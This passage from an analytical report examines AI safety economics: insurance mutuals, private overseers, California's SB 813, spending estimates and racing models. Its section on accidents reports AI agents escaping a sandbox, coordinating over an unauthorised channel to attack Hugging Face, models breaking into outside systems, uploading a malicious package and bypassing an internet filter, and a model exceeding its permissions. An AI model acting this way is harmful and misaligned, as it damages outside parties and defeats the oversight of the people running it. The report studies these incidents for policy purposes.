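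Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist and Dattani helped found and which could benefit from a requirement to buy AI insurance. He says the company didn't fund his research. His finding that major developers can pay for large accidents works, if anything, against the company's interest, since the usual argument for compulsory insurance is that firms can't pay.

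### Making rivals pay for each other's accidents

Trout would prefer the single insurer to be a mutual, meaning its customers own it. In September 2026, Dattani and his co-authors developed this idea by proposing a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

If five developers share all losses equally, a $20 billion accident at one of them costs each $4 billion. The other four lose $16 billion between them, so they have a strong reason to check beforehand whether the fifth is being careless. They also understand the technology better than any official or ordinary insurer. Pooling research would help with the public-good problem, because the developers would share the cost.

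Sharing losses also means that a careless member loses $4 billion instead of $20 billion, so it has less reason to take care unless the other members catch it. The mutual would have to inspect its members closely and charge the careless ones more.

The American nuclear industry has tried something similar. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer considered its ratings when setting premiums. American law also makes every reactor's operator contribute to a pool of about $16 billion if any reactor has a big enough accident.

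But most of those companies were local monopolies, so a power company in Ohio lost nothing if one in Georgia copied its safety procedures. OpenAI, by contrast, would be letting its competitors Anthropic and Google see how its unreleased models work. The members could also use the mutual's standards to slow down whichever of them was ahead, or agree to charge new members premiums they couldn't afford. The concern that an antitrust waiver would create a cartel therefore applies to a mutual too.

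The mutual would also have a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it had to pay. If its cover stopped at $20 billion, a $5 trillion disaster would cost it no more than a $20 billion one. Its members might insist on strong protection against $20 billion accidents that happen once in 20 years, while neglecting much rarer disasters that would cost the public far more.

### Competing private regulators

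In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose dividing the regulator's job in two. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and licensed private companies would work out how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these overseers but could choose which, and the government would take away the licences of overseers whose clients do badly.

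The overseers compete to meet the government's targets at the lowest cost to developers. One might win customers by finding a way to test a model in two days instead of two months. A government agency has no competitors, so it could keep using the slow test without losing customers. Private overseers can also pay the salaries that AI researchers expect, which few governments do.

This works best for harms that happen often enough to count. Suppose the government decides that chatbots may give dangerous medical advice in at most one answer in 100,000. Officials can check a million answers from each overseer's clients without needing to understand how anybody tested the models. If one overseer's clients have chatbots that give dangerous advice 40 times, rather than the ten allowed, that overseer has failed to meet the standard.

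When disasters are rare, the government can't use their frequency to compare private overseers. If each of ten overseers allowed its clients a combined one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster every year, the first disaster would take about a century on average to occur. Until then, a strict overseer and a lax one would have identical records. The government would have to judge their methods, and for that it would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

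Developers, meanwhile, would know which overseer was lax. Credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies choose who judges them. Banks that sold mortgage securities before 2008 paid agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere. According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 later lost it. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that more competition had made ratings less informative. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies rated companies more generously, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

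An AI overseer could face an even stronger temptation. If Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture is a guide, one client might be worth $200 million a year. Suppose an overseer is worth $1 billion and could keep that client by approving a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Even if the disaster were certain to destroy the overseer, the approval would add only $1 million to its expected losses. The overseer is far more judgment-proof than the developer it supervises. An insurer with $20 billion of cover at stake would expect to lose $20 million from the same added risk.

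A levy on developers would reduce this temptation if the government also chose the overseers. A field experiment in India found that a package of similar reforms made pollution auditors' reports more accurate. But if developers can't choose their overseer, overseers have less reason to find cheaper and faster methods, which removes much of the scheme's benefit.

### What California enacted

California came close to creating such a market. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, the bill originally had the state's attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* explains that certification might have protected developers in civil lawsuits. That protection would have given developers strong reasons both to get certified and to look for an undemanding certifier.

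The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much milder. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by the start of 2028 how AI auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an auditor will have to explain its methods and demonstrate enough technical expertise. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent their findings or fail to keep their computers secure.

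The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these auditors, and it doesn't set any outcome that developers have to achieve. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The law is closer to a quality mark for auditors than to Hadfield and Clark's market. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a public register of AI auditors.

Legislators also dropped the protection from lawsuits. If a developer has had an audit that follows the state's standards and its model hurts someone, the court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. By Shavell's reasoning, this is a sensible compromise, because a developer that passes an audit can still be held liable for harm. It also makes a lenient audit less valuable, since the victim's lawyers can point out how lenient it was. However, it gives developers less reason to pay for an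 audit.

Auditors may accept payment from the developers they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor could still worry that it will lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The law's reporting rules may help a little. Each auditor must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods and of any changes in its funding that bear on its independence, so either body might notice if the methods are lax.

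SB 813 could be useful to customers such as hospitals, which could insist on an audit from an approved organisation. It does much less for outsiders, because a developer can decline to have anyone examine how it handles risks to them.

### When nobody is left to sue

Human extinction would leave no victims to sue, no courts and no insurers to pay claims. The probability of a lawsuit, q in Shavell's formula, would be zero, so liability would give a developer no incentive for safety beyond any fear of death its staff already have. His model then clearly implies using regulation alone.

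Weil's punitive damages could still help if a smaller, survivable accident came before extinction. Suppose we value each of eight billion lives at only $1 million, far less than American regulators do. If a developer's carelessness creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected loss is $8 billion. If there is a 2% chance of a smaller accident that lets courts collect damages, the right punitive award is $400 billion, which the largest developers might just be able to pay. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would call for an award of $400 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Punitive damages therefore can't cover the most alarming risks.

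Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against extinction, but argues that measures against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have common causes. A stronger sandbox would probably reduce both risks, since it would hold back an agent trying to attack one company as well as one trying to do something much worse. Other precautions may not reduce the risk of extinction. A model that can distinguish a test from real use might cause no accidents until it could cause a very large one, and courts and insurers would then have had no warning to act on.

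Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and spend the money on safety. He says the premiums for extinction would really be a tax. To set that tax, officials would have to estimate the risk themselves, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

Licensed overseers can stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it, so unlike liability, they don't depend on someone surviving to sue. They are the only private supervisors in this group who could act directly to prevent extinction. But the government would have to require developers to hire them, decide how much risk is too much, and be prepared to revoke the licences of overseers who allow more. Such a scheme is a form of government oversight, and it needs officials who can recognise a bad overseer before a disaster.

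## Whether developers in fact spend too little on safety

A developer spends too little on safety if another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm. Theory gives reasons to expect this but doesn't establish that it is happening. To judge that, we need some idea of how much developers spend and how much they should spend.

### What developers spend

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power. The most useful figure comes from Anthropic's own results, in which about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

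Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. But Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety, and one week may not be typical of the year. The figure is well below Jensen Huang's guess that AI laboratories put 20% of their effort into evaluating safety, though it measures computing power rather than effort.

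We can convert the 6% very roughly into dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) calculates from the same filing that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending, or about $6.5 billion, went on something other than paying customers. If all of that was research, 6% would be $390 million in six months, or 2.4% of Anthropic's revenue. The true figure for safety computing may be lower, because some of the $6.5 billion went on free users and internal use. The estimate excludes salaries.

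This estimate also leaves out the cost of delay, which company accounts don't record and which could easily be the biggest item. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If postponing its next model by six weeks costs the company just 5% of six weeks' revenue, it loses about $390 million, as much as the estimate for half a year of safety computing.

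Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said the company had to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. But money doesn't seem to limit its safety work, since Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, by thezvi's account. Chips are harder to get. The company says demand for its computing power has usually exceeded what it has, so a chip used for safety research can't serve customers or train a better model.

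Staff numbers are even less clear. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The number depends a lot on who is counted as safety staff. An engineer who guards a model's weights, for example, might not appear in a count of safety researchers.

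Outsiders know even less about most other developers' safety spending. The research organisation Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, but only into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier laboratories are disclosing less than they used to.

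Some researchers have counted publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of developers' papers and blog posts into safety, capabilities and other. Such counts are hard to interpret, because a company that publishes its safety research but keeps its best training methods secret will appear to do little besides safety research.

Promises are also a poor guide to spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month after its two leaders resigned. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled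 every year, the pledged amount would be only 2.5% of the total in 2026.

### How much society should spend

The best-known attempt to calculate the right amount of safety spending is Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones, an economist at Stanford, noticed that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. The comparison made him think economists could analyse extinction like any other risk of death, though he doesn't claim that the pandemic spending was ideal.

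In his model, a person divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives some years from now. She should keep spending on safety until the last dollar buys a chance of survival worth exactly as much to her as a dollar of consumption. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the rest of her life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so she should spend a little under 2% of her income.

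For his main calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years and that no amount of spending could remove more than half of it. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and he gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%.

He then varies the assumptions at random, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2%, and the best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP. In most cases, it is at least 1%, which for the United States is about $290 billion a year. Spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. If people also care about future generations, the figure could reach 29.5%, according to klementoninvesting, an investment newsletter.

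However, the 15.8% looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending that much for ten years costs a person 1.58 years' income. By his formula, this spending removes about two-thirds of the removable risk, which lowers the chance of extinction by 0.33 percentage points. He values her survival at roughly 120 years' income, after allowing for her being ten years older. The reduction is therefore worth about 0.4 years' income to her, but she has paid nearly four times that.

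The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare ten years of spending with the loss of one year's consumption. Jones avoids this in his introduction by spreading the total people would pay over 10 or 20 years. The table below uses his formula and his other assumptions, and the last column counts the cost of all ten years.

| Risk of extinction | Best yearly spending, formula as written (% of GDP) | Best yearly spending, counting ten years of cost (% of GDP) |
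|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 33 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 15.8 |

When the full cost is counted, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the survey didn't limit the risk to the next ten years. Anyone who accepts those estimates should still want to spend an enormous amount, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% can't use this calculation to justify the spending.

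The zero in the table shouldn't be taken literally either, because it depends on the assumption that early spending achieves very little. The formula implies that the first 0.1% of a year's GDP, about $29 billion, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk. If that spending removed 1% instead, it would be worth six times its cost even when the total risk is 1%. Since the world has spent so little on AI safety, some cheap improvements may well remain.

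Growiec and Prettner reach an even stronger conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to eliminate it. They compare this with an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and call the underinvestment "colossal". But they calculated what people would pay to remove the risk completely, and no amount of safety spending is guaranteed to do that. The share of publications about safety is also a poor guide to the share of consumption spent on it.

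Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other scientists called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the scientists chose the figure by judgment rather than calculation.

Gan models how a laboratory might find extra computing power for safety. In his scenario, the laboratory begins with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. In one version, it cuts capability research to about 41% and raises safety to about 14%. This lowers that chance to 55% and delays the laboratory's final level of capability by only five weeks. The delay is short partly because Gan assumes that halving the chips used for research slows the research by less than a third.

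If these numbers were right, higher safety spending would be well worth the cost, but they come from a scenario rather than from data. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes safety research is productive enough that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. If it is much less productive than that, devoting the same chips to it would reduce the risk by much less.

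Judging whether another $1 billion of safety spending is worthwhile doesn't require knowing the total risk, only how much the spending would reduce it. If a disaster would cost society $5 trillion, the spending is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than one in 5,000. For a developer that could lose at most $500 billion, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by more than one in 500. Projects between these two thresholds are worth doing for society but not for the developer. Some such projects seem likely to exist, but confirming this would require examining actual projects, and the companies hold that information.

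### What the accidents reveal

Outsiders can observe accidents more easily than safety budgets. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their sandbox through previously unknown software flaws. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

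Anthropic had accidents too. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* adds that Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' safeguards for these tests.

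A developer spends too little on safety if it passes up a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent. American judges have used a version of this test since 1947, when Learned Hand applied it to the owner of a barge that had broken loose. An accident alone doesn't prove that a developer spent too little. Even the ideal developer in the earlier example left a 0.1% chance of disaster, because removing that risk would have cost more than it was worth.

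By that standard, the unknown software flaws count somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because defending against a weakness that nobody has found is expensive. But someone watching the agents should have noticed the 70,000 messages between systems that weren't supposed to communicate, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's mistake looks more avoidable, since checking that a test can't reach the real internet costs little compared with training the model. The three break-ins aren't independent evidence, though, because the same kind of mistake seems to have caused them all.

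An accident is stronger evidence that a developer is careless when careful developers rarely have one. Suppose a developer is initially equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful developers have a 10% chance of such an accident each year and careless ones have a 50% chance, an accident raises the probability that the developer is careless to 83%. If containing agents is so difficult that even careful developers have a 40% chance, and careless ones still have a 50% chance, the probability rises to only 56%.

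Two leading companies had accidents of the same kind within a few months. This could mean that both were careless or that the problem is very hard, and there is not enough history to say which is closer to the truth. Difficulty alone would not excuse the companies, since a developer that can't reliably contain its agents should perhaps test them less ambitiously until it can.

### What the pauses reveal

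Developers have also accepted serious delays for the sake of safety. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, as Ghaffary also reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

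In the same month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in August and later delayed its next model. It also moved about 150 engineers, just under 3% of its roughly 5,300 staff, to security, reliability and privacy. Some of them will do work that Anthropic would pay for anyway, because customers want a reliable service.

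A pause after a public accident is weak evidence of care, since almost any company would want to be seen doing something. In the earlier example, you thought it 83% likely that the developer was careless. Suppose a careful developer would certainly pause after the accident and a careless one would pause 80% of the time. If the developer pauses, your estimate of the chance that it is careless falls only to 80%.

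OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company found the problem in its own tests before the model reached customers. It had spent heavily on the model and gave up the revenue, at least for a while. Still, customers would have been the first to suffer from an agent that exceeded its instructions. Zuckerberg would predict that a company would hold back such a model to protect its own business, and he may be right. So the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats risks that fall only on outsiders.

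The pauses also raise the question of whether stronger safeguards, if they were worth several weeks of delay in August, were already worth it in June. A company can fairly answer that it learned from the accident. Few people had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack, and a developer that raises its estimate of a risk should also spend more on reducing it. But if its staff already knew about the danger, the sudden change suggests that the company had been spending too little and changed course because of the publicity. Records of what staff knew and recommended before July would help to settle this, but outsiders have seen few of them.

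### Safety grades and voluntary promises

Independent graders have generally given developers poor marks. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, with a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. According to NDTV, the institute again found in July 2026 that companies were lagging on safety.

These grades help readers compare companies, but they are less useful for deciding whether the whole industry spends too little, because the graders choose what deserves an A. The graders also rely heavily on what companies publish or agree to tell them. The institute has strong views of its own, and in 2023 it called for laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months.

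Checking companies against their own promises avoids some of this problem, because the companies set the standard. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House, most of them in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

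A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have excellent security and keep the details private so that thieves can't use them. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check these promises than that companies have broken them.

Companies can also keep a promise without doing much. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish policies for handling severe risks, and METR later counted 12 companies that had done so. Companies can still change these policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its commitment to pause.

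### The chemical industry's experiment

The chemical industry offers a longer record of what voluntary promises achieve. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main American chemical association started Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to promise to follow. For years the program had no outside inspectors and did not expel members that ignored the codes.

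In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme cleaned up faster than companies that hadn't joined. They studied more than 3,000 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using data on toxic emissions that the law required plants to report. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

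Members did no better than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, some companies had benefited from the programme's reputation while doing little of the work. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't fully isolate the programme's effect. The dirtier companies may have had older plants that were harder to clean up.

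In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that Responsible Care had raised toxic pollution at its members' plants by about 16% relative to similar non-member plants. But in a separate paper, they found that it had reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while much of the pollution harms people outside the plant. If that explains the difference, voluntary programmes can work well where companies already bear much of the loss, but poorly where outsiders do.

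These studies were possible only because Congress had made chemical plants report their emissions in 1986, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI developers have no equivalent duty to report what they spend on safety or how much risk they create, so nobody can yet test their promises in the same way.

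## Whether competition raises or lowers safety investment

Mark Zuckerberg expects competition to make AI safer, because customers will choose the agents they trust. Askell and her colleagues at OpenAI expected it to make developers cut corners on safety. Both could be right about different kinds of competition, because a company competing for customers has different reasons to be careful than a company racing for a prize that only the winner gets.

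### A race for a single prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger proportion into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

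A much simpler game, with invented rules, shows why. Suppose n developers each put a share of their budget into speed and spend the rest on safety. A developer's chance of winning is proportional to what it puts into speed. If it puts in 30% and wins, there is a 30% chance that its AI fails and the prize is worth nothing. So a developer that puts a share x into speed, while its rivals' shares add up to R, can expect to receive this fraction of the prize:

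x(1 − x) / (x + R)

More speed raises its chance of winning, x / (x + R), but lowers the chance that the prize is worth having, 1 − x. If every developer makes the best choice given what the others are doing, they all choose

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

Each developer puts 33% into speed when two compete and 44% when five compete. The chance that the winner's AI fails also rises from 33% to 44%.

A developer with no rivals would put almost nothing into speed, because it would win anyway. Most of the danger therefore comes from having any rival at all. Going from five developers to ten raises the risk by only three percentage points, and a merger between two of the five would lower it by less than two. (The game ignores the benefits of getting AGI sooner, so it can't tell us how fast developers ought to go.)

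When more developers join a race, total safety spending can rise even as the race becomes more dangerous. Suppose each developer has $10 billion. Two developers would spend about $13 billion on safety in total, and five would spend about $28 billion. The race between five is still more dangerous, because each developer takes fewer precautions and only the winner's precautions matter.

### Racing at an expected loss

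In this game, a winner whose AI fails loses only the prize. But a large enough disaster would hurt every developer, including those that had nothing to do with it. Suppose it costs each of them d times the value of the prize. They then choose

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1 + dn)

The extra dn term makes developers more careful. But once there are more than 2 + 1/d developers, each expects to lose from the race overall. The table shows the results for a $500 billion prize and a disaster that also costs each developer $500 billion, so d is 1.

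| Developers | Chance of disaster if the winner risks only the prize | Chance of disaster if it also costs every developer $500bn | Each developer's expected gain in that case ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 100 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | −71 |
| 10 | 47% | 31% | −121 |

All five developers in the third row would be better off if nobody raced. But if one dropped out, the other four would keep racing, with a 27% chance of disaster. The developer that left would have no chance of the prize and would expect to lose $136 billion, compared with $71 billion if it stayed, so it stays.

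Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI first has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if it goes well, a disaster costs every firm $200 billion, and any firm's AI has a 40% chance of causing one. The winner expects to gain $60 billion and lose $80 billion, a net loss of $20 billion, but a firm that lets a rival win expects to lose the whole $80 billion. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect these firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some people who run AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

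*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same behaviour by treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. Waiting is normally valuable because it lets the firm learn more about the risk. But if a rival could take everything in the meantime, waiting may be worth less than making a bad investment today. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region".

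Nobody knows whether the nine leading developers are above the critical number. In the simple game, that number is 12 if a disaster would cause each developer a loss a tenth as large as the prize, but only three if the loss would be as large as the prize.

In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra computing power can make the race safer because they spend some of it on safety, so a government that capped computing power could make things worse. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and UChicago Harris adds that a cautious government-backed AGI project could also help. Both ideas have drawbacks that a model of speed and safety leaves out. With fewer developers, customers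 would probably pay more, and fewer organizations would control a very powerful technology.

The model also suggests that a developer can gain by slowing down alone, if its rivals believe its promise to do so. In the simple game, suppose two developers risk only the prize, and one binds itself to put 28% into speed instead of 33%. Its rival's best response is to slow down slightly too, to 32%. The chance of disaster falls from 33% to 30%, and both developers do better, by 1% for the one that made the promise and 9% for its rival. If the developer promises 10% instead, the rival drops to 23% and the chance of disaster falls to 19%, but the developer's expected payoff is 19% lower than it was originally. So a developer can gain from a little restraint, but to be much safer it has to accept a lower expected payoff or persuade its rival to match it.

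### Competition for customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a more ordinary kind of competition, in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

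An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot. Here a is what the sale would cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, b is how expensive the remaining mistakes are, and β is how quickly training reduces them. If λ is the price of a unit of training, the agency wants

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Competition affects safety investment through A, the profit an agency loses when its costs rise. An agency with higher costs loses customers to its rivals, which gives it another reason to prevent mistakes. But its rivals gain what it loses, so agencies maximising their combined profits would ignore this effect. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

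If five agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, and β is 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for 53% more safety training than would maximise their combined profits. But each aims for 17% less than if there were only two agencies, because it has fewer sales to protect. Competition can therefore push safety above the level that maximises the industry's profits, even though each additional competitor lowers it.

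The industry's combined profit is a weak standard for judging safety, since a cartel would meet it. Tsoy also calculates the best level of safety, counting consumers' gains from cheaper services but not the harm that accidents do to them. The five agencies fall about 3% short of this level. They would exceed it if there were more of them or if their services were more alike.

The provider has the same role as a frontier AI developer, and its incentives are weaker. One round of safety training improves the chatbots of all its customers, but the provider has to bargain with each customer over the fee and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose training costs $7 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten agencies. If bargaining gives the provider half of each agency's benefit, it would earn only $5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay for it together,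 but nobody negotiates on behalf of all ten.

Tsoy's result therefore supports Zuckerberg less than it seems to. The competition that raises safety is between the developer's customers. The developer has no rivals in the main model and doesn't pay for accidents. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk, because he is studying smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training.

### Who gets hurt, and what the loser keeps

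The travel agencies and the racing developers behave differently for two reasons. An agency suffers from its own chatbot's mistakes, while a disaster in the race hurts everyone. An agency that falls slightly behind also keeps most of its customers, while a developer that comes second gets nothing.

Other industries suggest that competition's effect on safety depends heavily on who gets hurt. After Congress opened American airlines to competition in 1978, the fatal accident rate kept falling. The safety rules that Congress kept may explain much of the decline, but an airline also loses business if people think it is unsafe, because its own passengers die when its planes crash. With exhaust tests, by contrast, the driver wants his car to pass and other people breathe the fumes. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that testing stations in New York State were more likely to pass a car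 when they had more competitors nearby.

Trout expects a similar split in AI. He thinks fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But he argues that developers are neglecting research into catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

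Competition can also weaken a developer's incentive to protect its reputation. In the earlier example, a developer kept its promise to test its models only if the chance of being caught breaking it was above 0.2% a year. If new competitors halved its future profits, that threshold would double to 0.4%. Similarly, Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks with more market power took fewer risks, apparently because they had more to lose.

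Frontier AI doesn't yet look like a race in which the loser gets nothing. Several developers are earning billions of dollars, and a lead lasts months. But developers act on what they expect, and Trout treats their leaders as rational actors who think the winner of the race to AGI would decide humanity's fate. A small lead could also become permanent if AI begins to improve itself. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. If he is right, competition among developers is becoming more like such a race and less like the market for travel chatbots.

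### What rivals know about each other

A developer's caution also depends on how close it thinks its rivals are. In a model published in 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that developers can be more dangerous when they know how close the others are. As Emery, Park and Trager (2022) describe the model in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its performance is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI then works safely with a probability equal to the safety level it chose.

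Suppose one team has an ability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, and both would rather risk a disaster than lose. The stronger team can choose a safety level of just under 0.6 and still be sure of winning, which leaves about a 40% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's ability is 0.85, the stronger one must lower its safety level to 0.05 to be sure of winning, and disaster is 95% likely. Learning each other's abilities therefore leads teams to choose more safety when their abilities are far apart and less when they are close. Armstrong and his co-authors found that if the teams are hostile enough to each other, the second effect outweighs the first.

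Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on assuming that the slightest lead guarantees victory. If luck also matters, a team gains less by cutting corners, and most teams that know their position in the race become more careful. Public knowledge then often makes the race safer. Frontier AI surely involves some luck, since nobody can plan when a better algorithm will be discovered, but it's hard to say whether it involves enough to reverse the 2016 result.

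The 2016 model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and his co-authors find that the race is usually more dangerous if the loser's AI can cause one too. Teams that are behind tend to take more risks, and each team has less reason to invest in safety when everyone's safety also depends on other teams' precautions. The attack on Hugging Face shows that even an unreleased AI can do damage, so the second assumption seems more realistic.

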